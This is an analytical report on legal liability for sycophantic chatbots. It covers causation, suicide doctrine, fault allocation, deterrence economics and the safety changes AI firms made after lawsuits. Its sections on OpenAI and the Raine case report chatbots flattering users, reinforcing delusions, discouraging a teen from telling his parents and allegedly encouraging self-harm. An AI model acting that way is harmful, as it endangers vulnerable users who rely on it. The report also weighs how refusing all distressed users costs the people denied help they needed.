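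Doctors can add information about a patient's history, but so far they have published little. Moore and colleagues cite two clinical reports. The first describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little, and either could have contributed. In the second, Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them. That count may be too low, because the researchers could find only cases that staff had written down, and most patients had presumably never been asked about chatbots. The records also cannot show what would have happened to these 38 people without chatbots.

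OpenAI has data on far more people. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure.

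These numbers show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it harmed. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a random group of 800 million would include more than 2.5 million people with that illness alone. Many of them would show symptoms in some weeks whether or not they used a chatbot. The figures are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew. After publishing them, the company could hardly argue that a user in crisis was unforeseeable.

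### Whether it harmed this person

The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's wrong. California juries decide whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test the state's supreme court endorsed in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell* in predicting that the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI will probably depend on causation.

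A substantial factor does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. But if the same harm would have happened anyway, the wrong usually does not count as a substantial factor, so the but-for test still matters. In a design case, the plaintiff has to compare what happened with what would have happened under a safer design. If the man would have become just as ill while using version B, his design claim over version A fails, even if he would have stayed well without any chatbot.

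Statistics could help a plaintiff if they showed a large enough increase in risk. Suppose that each year 4 in 10,000 heavy users of version B become psychotic, compared with 6 in 10,000 similar users of version A. Version A would then account for two of its six cases, so each of the six users would have a one-in-three chance of being one of the extra cases. A civil plaintiff has to prove that causation is more likely than not. With only these statistics, all six would lose, even though version A's design had harmed two of them.

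If version A's rate were 12 in 10,000, the share would be 8/12, or two-thirds, and all twelve people could meet the standard, including the four who would have become ill anyway. In general, the share is 1 − 1/R, where R is the risk under version A divided by the risk under version B, so it exceeds one-half when R is greater than 2. The Ninth Circuit required a doubling of risk in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), which concerned a morning-sickness drug, because the plaintiffs had no good evidence about their own cases. None of the studies above gives a value for R for any chatbot.

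Chatbot plaintiffs do have evidence about their own cases. The man has a dated transcript, while a woman who took a pill has no record of what it did inside her body. The transcript might show that he first mentioned the porch lights as a passing worry, that the chatbot called it an insight, and that a week later he was repeating the chatbot's phrases to his sister. A psychiatrist could compare these dates with his medical records and consider other explanations, such as drugs, family history or a recent loss. Recovery after he stopped using the chatbot would also support his case, unless he began taking medication at the same time.

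### Earlier illness and suicide

Many of these users were ill or vulnerable before they opened a chatbot. That does not in itself excuse the developer, because a defendant can be liable for harm that a healthier person would not have suffered. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a car crash that caused her no bodily injury. The defense argued that she was already ill. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial because the jurors should have been able to consider whether the crash had triggered an illness she was predisposed to. But the judges added that if she would probably have developed schizophrenia eventually without the crash, the damages should reflect that.

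The rule helps a plaintiff more with the amount of damages than with liability. He must first prove a defect, and the consumer-expectations test depends on what ordinary users expect. If he claims only emotional harm in California, he must also show distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not endure. He must meet these requirements before he can recover for an injury that a sturdier person would have escaped.

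Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception, under which a negligent defendant can be liable for causing a mental condition in which the person cannot control the impulse to commit suicide. Under that rule, the family of a user who died in a psychotic state would have a better case than the family of someone whose despair a chatbot had merely endorsed. Some courts now place more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable, which favors plaintiffs whose relatives told a chatbot they planned to kill themselves.

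Developers can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which parents sued a church whose pastors had counseled their suicidal son. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. A developer could compare its chatbot to the pastors. The plaintiffs would answer that they are suing over replies that made the user worse, not over a failure to rescue him.

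If a user attacks someone else, the developer may argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the developer of responsibility. The Judicial Council of California treats this as an affirmative defense, so the developer has to prove it. In the case brought by Suzanne Adams's estate, OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen such violence. Messages in which her son described her as part of a plot against him would make that difficult.

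### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI used several of these arguments when it answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. Besides blaming Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, it said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he began using the chatbot. It said he had increased his dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. It also said he had told ChatGPT that people around him had not responded when he sought their help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months.

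Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." He said the company had ignored evidence that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents, and had no explanation for the last hours of his life, when the family says the chatbot encouraged him. No court has decided which account is right. OpenAI filed the chat logs under seal, so outsiders cannot check the number of referrals or see what ChatGPT wrote next.

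Adam's earlier symptoms could help either side. OpenAI argues that he was already at high risk and might have died even if ChatGPT had responded well. The Raines can respond that he described his state of mind to ChatGPT, so the danger was foreseeable and a careful company would have done more. They have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, but not that he was well before he used it.

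The referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT often did what it should have, but not that it did so consistently. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots both discouraged and encouraged self-harm in their small sample, and many sensible replies would not cancel out a harmful one at the worst moment. For a claim about sycophancy, the important evidence would be whether ChatGPT kept recommending help after Adam objected, or instead gave in.

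### Dividing the fault

If jurors find that both the user and the developer were at fault, they usually assign each a percentage. In California the user's share reduces the damages but never eliminates them. Since 2023, a plaintiff in most Florida negligence cases recovers nothing if he is more than 50% at fault. With damages of $1 million, a user who was 60% at fault would receive $400,000 in California and nothing in Florida. However, a court might not let jurors count a suicide against the person who died. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because its duty was to prevent her from doing so.

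Jurors may also want to blame the chatbot itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories, about a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three parties.

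Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) had assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of them. Once the system was no longer an option, participants gave some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 cases in which they had blamed the system (73%). In 26 of 95 cases (27%), the victim or the user received more than they would have if everyone's share had been scaled up equally. Equal scaling could explain the other increases.

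The stories treated the victim and the user as different people, but in most sycophancy suits they are the same person, so any blame shifted from the chatbot to either of them counts against the plaintiff. Suppose a juror in Florida first assigns 45% of the fault to the user, 40% to the developer and 15% to the chatbot. If the juror then gives the chatbot's share to the developer, the user is still 45% at fault and recovers 55% of his losses. If the juror instead divides the chatbot's share between the user and the developer in proportion to their existing shares, the user's share rises to 45/85, or about 53%, and he recovers nothing.

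The weight-loss story is the closest of the four to the suits against OpenAI. A man with kidney problems follows a diet that a friend got from a chatbot, and ignores the chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they assigned the man 64% of the fault on average. Because the researchers designed this story so that the deploying company did nothing to cause the harm, the figure does not predict a verdict against OpenAI. Still, it suggests that jurors may hold a plaintiff responsible for ignoring a chatbot's advice to get help, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did.

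None of the stories involved psychological harm, and the participants neither heard from lawyers nor deliberated as a jury. They might judge a delusional user more gently than a careless dieter, or more harshly if they find his beliefs absurd. Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about legal cutoffs like Florida's. These participants rarely moved a party's share across the cutoff, doing so in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in a group not told of one. A plaintiff's lawyer in Florida should therefore not expect jurors to lower the user's share just because they know he would otherwise get nothing.

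## How liability enters a developer's calculation

A plaintiff who proves that a defect caused an injury wins compensation for harm that has already happened. Whether the developer makes the model less sycophantic for future users depends on how much it expects to pay if it doesn't change the model, and on the cheapest way to reduce that amount. Economists call the effect of expected liability on behavior "deterrence."

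### The Hand formula, care and activity

The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Because the harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and so had to bear a third of its own loss from the sinking.

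For sycophancy, B is the burden of retraining the model, including anything users lose, and P × L is the harm that retraining would prevent.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why liability should lead companies to take the right amount of care. Suppose a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident that does harm h is p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays for every accident, so its own cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the x that minimizes this sum. Under negligence, the company pays for accidents only if it takes less care than courts require. If courts require that same x, meeting the standard is cheaper than falling short, so both rules produce the same level of care.

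Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that the two rules affect the amount of activity differently. A driver who is never negligent pays for none of the accidents he causes, so negligence law gives him no reason to drive less. Under strict liability he would pay for them, so he would consider them when deciding whether to drive. For a chatbot developer, care includes training and testing, and activity includes how many hours people spend talking to the model and whether the app prompts them to come back. Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot observe, such as checking the mirror often while driving. Training a model involves many choices that no jury will examine. If courts decide that ChatGPT is a service and leave plaintiffs with negligence, OpenAI will have less reason to limit heavy use or to take precautions that jurors would never see.

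### Whether product liability makes products safer

The theory assumes that injured people sue, win and collect in full. It also barely accounts for what companies would do without liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that regulation and the fear of losing sales already make many widely sold products fairly safe. For example, after seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The benefit of liability is only the safety it adds, and for each dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

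Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of three industries in which liability rose steeply. Product liability claims cost makers of small aircraft $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. Suits against makers of a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217, and the vaccine stayed the same. A study of cars found no measurable effect of liability on deaths, although its author thought liability had sometimes hastened improvements.

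Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, answer that these studies measured the effect of moving from negligence to strict liability, so they do not show how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. They add that lawsuits inform consumers and regulators, so some of the pressure that Polinsky and Shavell attribute to the market comes from litigation. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives, which found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave companies no clear direction. They also value the right to hold a company to account for a wrongful injury, regardless of its effect on the accident rate.

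In their reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell deny that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They point out that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents.

Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports liability more strongly for sycophantic chatbots than for aircraft. Pilots have good reason to ask about a plane's safety record, and federal regulators watch the industry closely. Chatbot users often prefer the model that flatters them, and few rules address sycophancy. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that markets respond weakly when an injury is rare or hard to trace to a product. They also see a stronger case for liability to strangers, because people who were never customers cannot take their business elsewhere. That would apply to a delusional user's neighbors. But publicity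 can also change a company's behavior quickly. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days of users posting screenshots, months before the Raines sued.

### A disclaimer or a redesign

Suppose a model causes 40 serious injuries a year, each doing $5 million of harm, and 15% of the injured people collect damages in full. The others never connect the injury with the chatbot, never sue, or lose. The developer's expected liability is 40 × 5 × 0.15, or $30 million a year. It has two ways to reduce this:

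- A disclaimer costs $1 million a year and prevents two injuries. It also helps the developer defeat some claims, so only 8% of the injured collect. The total is 1 + (38 × 5 × 0.08), or $16.2 million.
- A redesign costs $20 million a year and prevents 30 injuries, but gives the developer no new defense. The total is 20 + (10 × 5 × 0.15), or $27.5 million.

The table compares these totals under other assumptions, in millions of dollars a year. The last row counts all the harm, whoever bears it, but leaves out legal expenses.

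| | No change | Disclaimer | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost | 30 | 16.2 | 27.5 |
| Developer's cost if the disclaimer defeats no claims | 30 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Developer's cost if payment rates double | 60 | 31.4 | 35 |
| Total social cost | 200 | 191 | 70 |

The redesign costs $20 million and prevents $150 million of harm, so a developer that omits it is negligent under the Hand formula. But because the developer pays for only a small share of the harm, it still chooses the disclaimer.

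The disclaimer would remain the cheaper choice even if it defeated only about one in 14 of the claims that would otherwise succeed, reducing the payment rate from 15% to just under 14%. Courts that follow comment l would give the disclaimer little weight in a design case, but it could still defeat warning claims and support a misuse defense.

Higher expected damages alone may not change the choice. If payment rates double to 30% and 16%, the disclaimer is still cheaper, at 31.4 against 35. The rates would have to reach about two and a half times their original level for the redesign to cost less.

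Two assumptions in the table make the redesign look worse than it might be. The first is that a developer adopts only one measure. If the disclaimer prevented the same share of injuries and defeated the same share of claims after a redesign, using both would cost 24.8 at the original payment rates. At double those rates, using both would cost 28.6, less than the 31.4 for the disclaimer alone. The second assumption is that people injured by the redesigned model collect damages as often as before. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, they would collect nothing, and the redesign would cost only 20. That is more than the disclaimer costs at the original rates (16.2) but much less than it costs at double those rates.

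### What else the developer would count

The example leaves out small harms to many people. Suppose sycophancy also costs two million users an average of $50 each in quarrels and bad decisions. That adds $100 million of harm, but nobody sues over $50, so it adds nothing to the developer's expected liability.

Shavell's survey gives an example of how costly such a gap can be. A loss of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the probability of the loss to 1%. Suing would cost the victim 200, so he does not sue, the injurer takes no care, and society loses 100. If the injurer knew that the victim would sue, it would take care, and the expected total cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be 4. A developer might likewise fix only the harms that lead to lawsuits. It could train its model to be careful when users mention suicide but leave it just as flattering when they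 describe a quarrel with a sister.

Punitive damages can make up for claims that nobody brings. If only 15% of victims collect, awards would have to be about 6.7 times the harm for the developer to bear the full cost. The K.G.M. jury added punitive damages equal to her compensation. Doing so in every case would have the same effect as doubling the payment rates. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that this one-to-one ratio may be the constitutional limit when compensatory damages are substantial. But jurors might punish only a developer that knew of the danger and did no more than post a disclaimer. If they doubled awards only then, the disclaimer would cost the developer 31.4 and the redesign would still cost 27.5.

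Damage to its reputation could also give the developer a reason to choose the redesign. The disclaimer costs the developer $11.3 million less than the redesign but leaves 28 more injuries, so the redesign would be cheaper if each additional injury lost the developer more than about $400,000 in business. That would happen only if customers heard about the injuries and blamed the model.

Competition for users may have the opposite effect. In Myra Cheng's experiments, people were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. If the redesign drove away subscribers worth more than $2 million a year in profit, the disclaimer would be cheaper even if it defeated no claims.

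Liability that applied to every developer would reduce the fear of losing users to a rival, but some rivals could not pay the damages. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, however many people its chatbot injures. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A small company may also cause too few injuries to justify an expensive fix. If it had a tenth of the users and caused four injuries a year, its expected liability would be $3 million, far below the $20 million cost of the redesign.

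### Insurance

Shavell finds that a company with liability insurance still has a reason to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful it is and sets the premium accordingly. In the example, full coverage would cost the developer about $30 million a year with no changes and $7.5 million after the redesign. If the insurer could not tell the two models apart and charged the same for both, a fully insured developer would gain nothing by redesigning. Shavell expects companies in that position to buy partial coverage, which leaves them with some of the risk and therefore some reason to be careful.

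Some insurers are now trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, the basic coverage most businesses buy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model policy forms, produced the exclusions. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. Another removes only the last of these, and a third applies to bodily injury and property damage under a policy's products coverage. The definition of generative AI in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which includes every chatbot in these lawsuits. The insurer Berkley has written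 an even wider exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, Carrier Management reported that insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies didn't mention AI. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The law firm Fenwick also sees insurers adding explicit terms on AI to policies that had none, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

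A developer that can pay its own judgments has a stronger incentive to prevent claims when it loses insurance coverage, because it would have to pay them itself. If an uninsured developer cannot pay, its victims may collect nothing, and no insurer will require it to test for sycophancy. The exclusions may matter less to a user who suffered only a delusion, because many courts already interpret "bodily injury" in these policies to exclude purely emotional harm.

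Insurance also gives developers little protection against the largest awards. ISO's new forms include an exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), and California already forbids companies to insure against them. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

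### Whether developers would test less

A developer that measures sycophancy may have to hand the results to plaintiffs in discovery. Proof that it knew of a danger supports claims for negligence, failure to warn and punitive damages. Ford's crash tests helped plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank. A developer might therefore avoid testing, or have its lawyers commission the tests to try to keep the results confidential.

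Plaintiffs in the federal social media litigation allege that Meta dropped a 2020 study after finding that people felt better when they stopped using Facebook for a week. Meta has said the study's method was flawed. Even if the allegation is true, the study came before most of the lawsuits, so Meta may have been more worried about bad publicity than about being sued.

Avoiding tests would do little to protect a developer. Not knowing about a risk is a weak defense to a warning claim and no defense under California's risk-benefit test, and jurors can treat a failure to test as careless. Plaintiffs' experts can also test a public model. Test results mainly hurt a developer that leaves its model unchanged, since a developer can use them to prove that it took care if it redesigns the model. OpenAI has continued to publish unfavorable results since the Raines sued, including the decline on self-harm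 in August 2026, but outsiders cannot tell which tests a company chose not to run.

### Later fixes as evidence

A company might leave a danger in place if fixing it could be used in court as evidence of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They may use those measures for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

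California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, mentions only negligence and culpable conduct. The plaintiff in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) blamed an accident on an aluminum gearbox, which the company later switched to malleable iron. The California Supreme Court held that section 1151 did not bar evidence of the change, because his claim was for strict liability. The court doubted that a mass producer would forgo an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits and damage to its public image, just to keep the change out of evidence.

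Suzanne Adams's estate sued in state court, so its lawyers could cite OpenAI's later improvements to support strict liability claims. Her son's estate sued in federal court, where its lawyers generally could not do so unless OpenAI denied that a safer model was feasible. If the state judge decided that ChatGPT was not a product, only negligence claims would remain, and section 1151 would restrict the evidence in state court too. Neither the state nor the federal rule covers changes made before the plaintiff was hurt, so people injured after April 2025 can cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. If a delusion developed over months, the parties may disagree about when the injury occurred.

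Ford's handling of the Pinto supports the court's reasoning in *Ault*. Polinsky and Shavell note that Ford modified the fuel tanks of older Pintos even though this might have looked like an admission of guilt. But a company that saves little by fixing a product may be more reluctant to do so. In the example, the redesign saves the developer only $2.5 million a year compared with making no change. If news of the redesign raised the payment rate on the previous year's 40 injuries from 15% to 20%, the increase would cost the developer $10 million, or four years of savings.

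### Models that refuse distressed users

A developer can also reduce its liability by having the chatbot say less. Suppose the developer in the example could end every conversation about mental distress at a cost of $4 million a year, reducing serious injuries to 15. Its total cost would be $15.25 million, less than with either the disclaimer or the redesign. The social cost would be $79 million, compared with $191 million for the disclaimer, but the $79 million excludes the loss to users who no longer got help they needed. If that help was worth more than $112 million, ending these conversations would be worse for society than posting the disclaimer.

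Tort law gives the developer little reason to count the loss of helpful conversations, because a user can sue over a harmful reply but would have trouble suing over a conversation that never took place.

Some users report benefits. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened to those students without the app.

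Liability has backfired in this way before, according to a study that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability increased the accident rate of small aircraft because it reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. If a cautious chatbot turns a user away, that user might similarly move to an app with fewer safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns more generally that if courts are biased against unfamiliar risks, companies will be reluctant to introduce new products, even ones safer than those already on sale.

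Developers have a commercial reason to avoid excessive refusal, because people stop paying for a chatbot that will not talk to them. Altman admitted that restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users, which suggests that OpenAI felt commercial pressure to loosen them. Developers can also reduce sycophancy without making chatbots refuse more often, though Chen's experiments suggest that the improvement may be smaller.

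## What companies changed after being sued

OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google have all changed how their chatbots treat vulnerable users since Megan Garcia filed the first suit in October 2024. Several of these changes cost more than a disclaimer would have, but many apply only to minors. OpenAI's best-documented reduction in sycophancy also came before anyone sued it over a suicide.

The table lists the main changes in order. "Limit" means a limit on access or use.

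| Date | Company | Change | Type | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Reminder in every chat that characters are not real people; notice after an hour | Warning | Garcia's suit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | Model | A suit by two Texas families, the same week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Model | Users' complaints |
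| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, with a training penalty for sycophancy | Model | Complaints and press reports since April |
| August 2025 | Meta | New training to keep chatbots off romance and self-harm with teenagers | Model | A Reuters investigation |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Limit | The Raines' suit, a month earlier |
| September–October 2025 | OpenAI | Routing of sensitive chats; retrained default model | Model | The Raines' suit; press reports of delusions |
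| October 2025 | OpenAI | Revised rule against tailored medical or legal advice without a professional | Contract term | No single event |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Limit | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Limit | Eight more suits in November and December |
| January 2026 | Meta | Pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | Limit | New Mexico trial about to start |
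| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model | Coordination of twelve California suits |
| April 2026 | Google | Easier access to crisis lines; training against reinforcing false beliefs | Model | The Gavalas suit, a month earlier |

The timing of these changes is weak evidence that lawsuits caused them, because lawsuits, news stories and official inquiries tended to arrive together. A company can also act because it expects to be sued. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update when Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI was already six months old.

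### OpenAI

OpenAI was studying the risks of heavy use well before the Raines sued. In the fall of 2024, according to Khaleej Times, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the finding gave OpenAI a reason to consider limiting heavy use. By August 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take a break during very long sessions.

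On August 26, the day the Raines filed their complaint, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation and promised parental controls "soon." It did not mention a lawsuit, but it wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update and that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so immediately.

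A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set a one-month deadline for the controls. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. Edwards's *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* (2025) connected the plan with the Raines' case in its headline, while OpenAI wrote that the work was already underway. Both could be right, since the company had begun building family features earlier that year and the alert closely matches the Raines' complaint that nobody told them about their son's flagged messages. The suit and its publicity probably brought the deadline forward and may have influenced what OpenAI built.

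OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation." This statement does not settle whether the lawsuits prompted its changes. A defendant has good reason to write this whether or not it is true, because crediting the plaintiffs could sound like an admission of fault.

OpenAI released parental controls at the end of September. Its *Introducing parental controls* described age prediction as a long-term project, and the company was still building the system in October 2025, according to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*. OpenAI began using the system in January 2026. ChatGPT now switches to a more protective version when it estimates that a user is under 18.

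Neither measure helps an adult such as the man with the suspicious neighbors. Age prediction could make his version more agreeable, since a company that can identify minors can relax the rules for everyone else. In the October 2025 post that the Raines reproduce, written seven weeks after the first suit, Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a "trusted contact" to notify, which might help him more if he chose one early enough.

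In August, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. It conceded that ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity and so reinforce it, and it promised an update that would bring such a user back to reality. It retrained the default model in early October. It also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Both changes could directly help a user like him.

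OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the company's scores on automated tests, as the share of replies that met its standards:

| Topic | Earlier GPT-5 | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
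| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The earlier model's low scores in the first row exaggerate how often it failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The October update is OpenAI's clearest attempt to stop ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions, and it came a month before users first sued the company over their own delusions. The Raines' earlier suit concerned suicide. However, newspapers had been reporting on delusional users such as Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks since the summer, so press coverage explains the update at least as well as litigation does.

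Users' complaints have pushed OpenAI both toward and away from sycophancy. When it released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users who missed the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 800 million weekly users, that could mean several hundred thousand people. The suits may have helped to end GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept offering it for six months after releasing a model that it had measured as much less sycophantic, and for more than five months after the Raines sued.

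### Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Character.AI first responded to Garcia mostly with notices, then built a separate model for teenagers after the Texas families sued. Its largest change came a year later, on October 29, 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and be limited to two hours a day until then. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers even when content filters work perfectly.

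Character.AI announced its ban after Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May and more families sued in September. That month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. It is impossible to separate the effects of these events, but the settlements cannot have caused the ban, because Character.AI and Google did not agree to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas until January 2026. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies paid or whether they promised further changes.

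The ban also cost Character.AI less than one might expect, because minors reportedly made up less than a tenth of its users and adults continued to use the same characters. By excluding minors, a company removes its most sympathetic potential plaintiffs without having to test whether its model is sycophantic.

Meta's changes to its chatbots began with press coverage rather than a lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that permitted the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after the reporter asked about them, and two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, about ten days before a trial in New Mexico, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls. The trial may have influenced the timing,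 although Meta had announced the controls the previous October.

Of the changes companies made after being sued, Google's most closely matched the complaint. The Gavalas family alleged that Gemini had drawn a man into a delusion, and a month later Google announced that it had trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. Google did not attribute this training to the suit, and it could easily have started earlier.

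Anthropic offers a rough comparison, since it is not a defendant in any of the psychological-harm suits described above. By August 2025, it had already published instructions for Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. A developer can evidently work on the problem without being sued. But Anthropic could see what was happening to its competitors, and it sells largely to businesses, so its conduct does not show what OpenAI would have done without the lawsuits.

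### The states' settlement with Meta

The most detailed product changes so far came from state governments' lawsuits over social media. On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, Meta settled the states' claims that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young people hooked and had misled the public about the risks. The states had sued under consumer-protection statutes and the federal law on children's online privacy. Meta denied wrongdoing.

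The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which is why some accounts put the total at $18 billion. Expert Institute reports that the main agreement requires Meta to pay $12.19 billion over ten years regardless of what its rivals do. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case on the day they announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

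Some terms become stricter if competitors accept similar ones. The table is based on the official summaries, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's statement to investors (2026).

| | Initial terms | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour per app |
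| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two terms | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payment under the main agreement | $12.19 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

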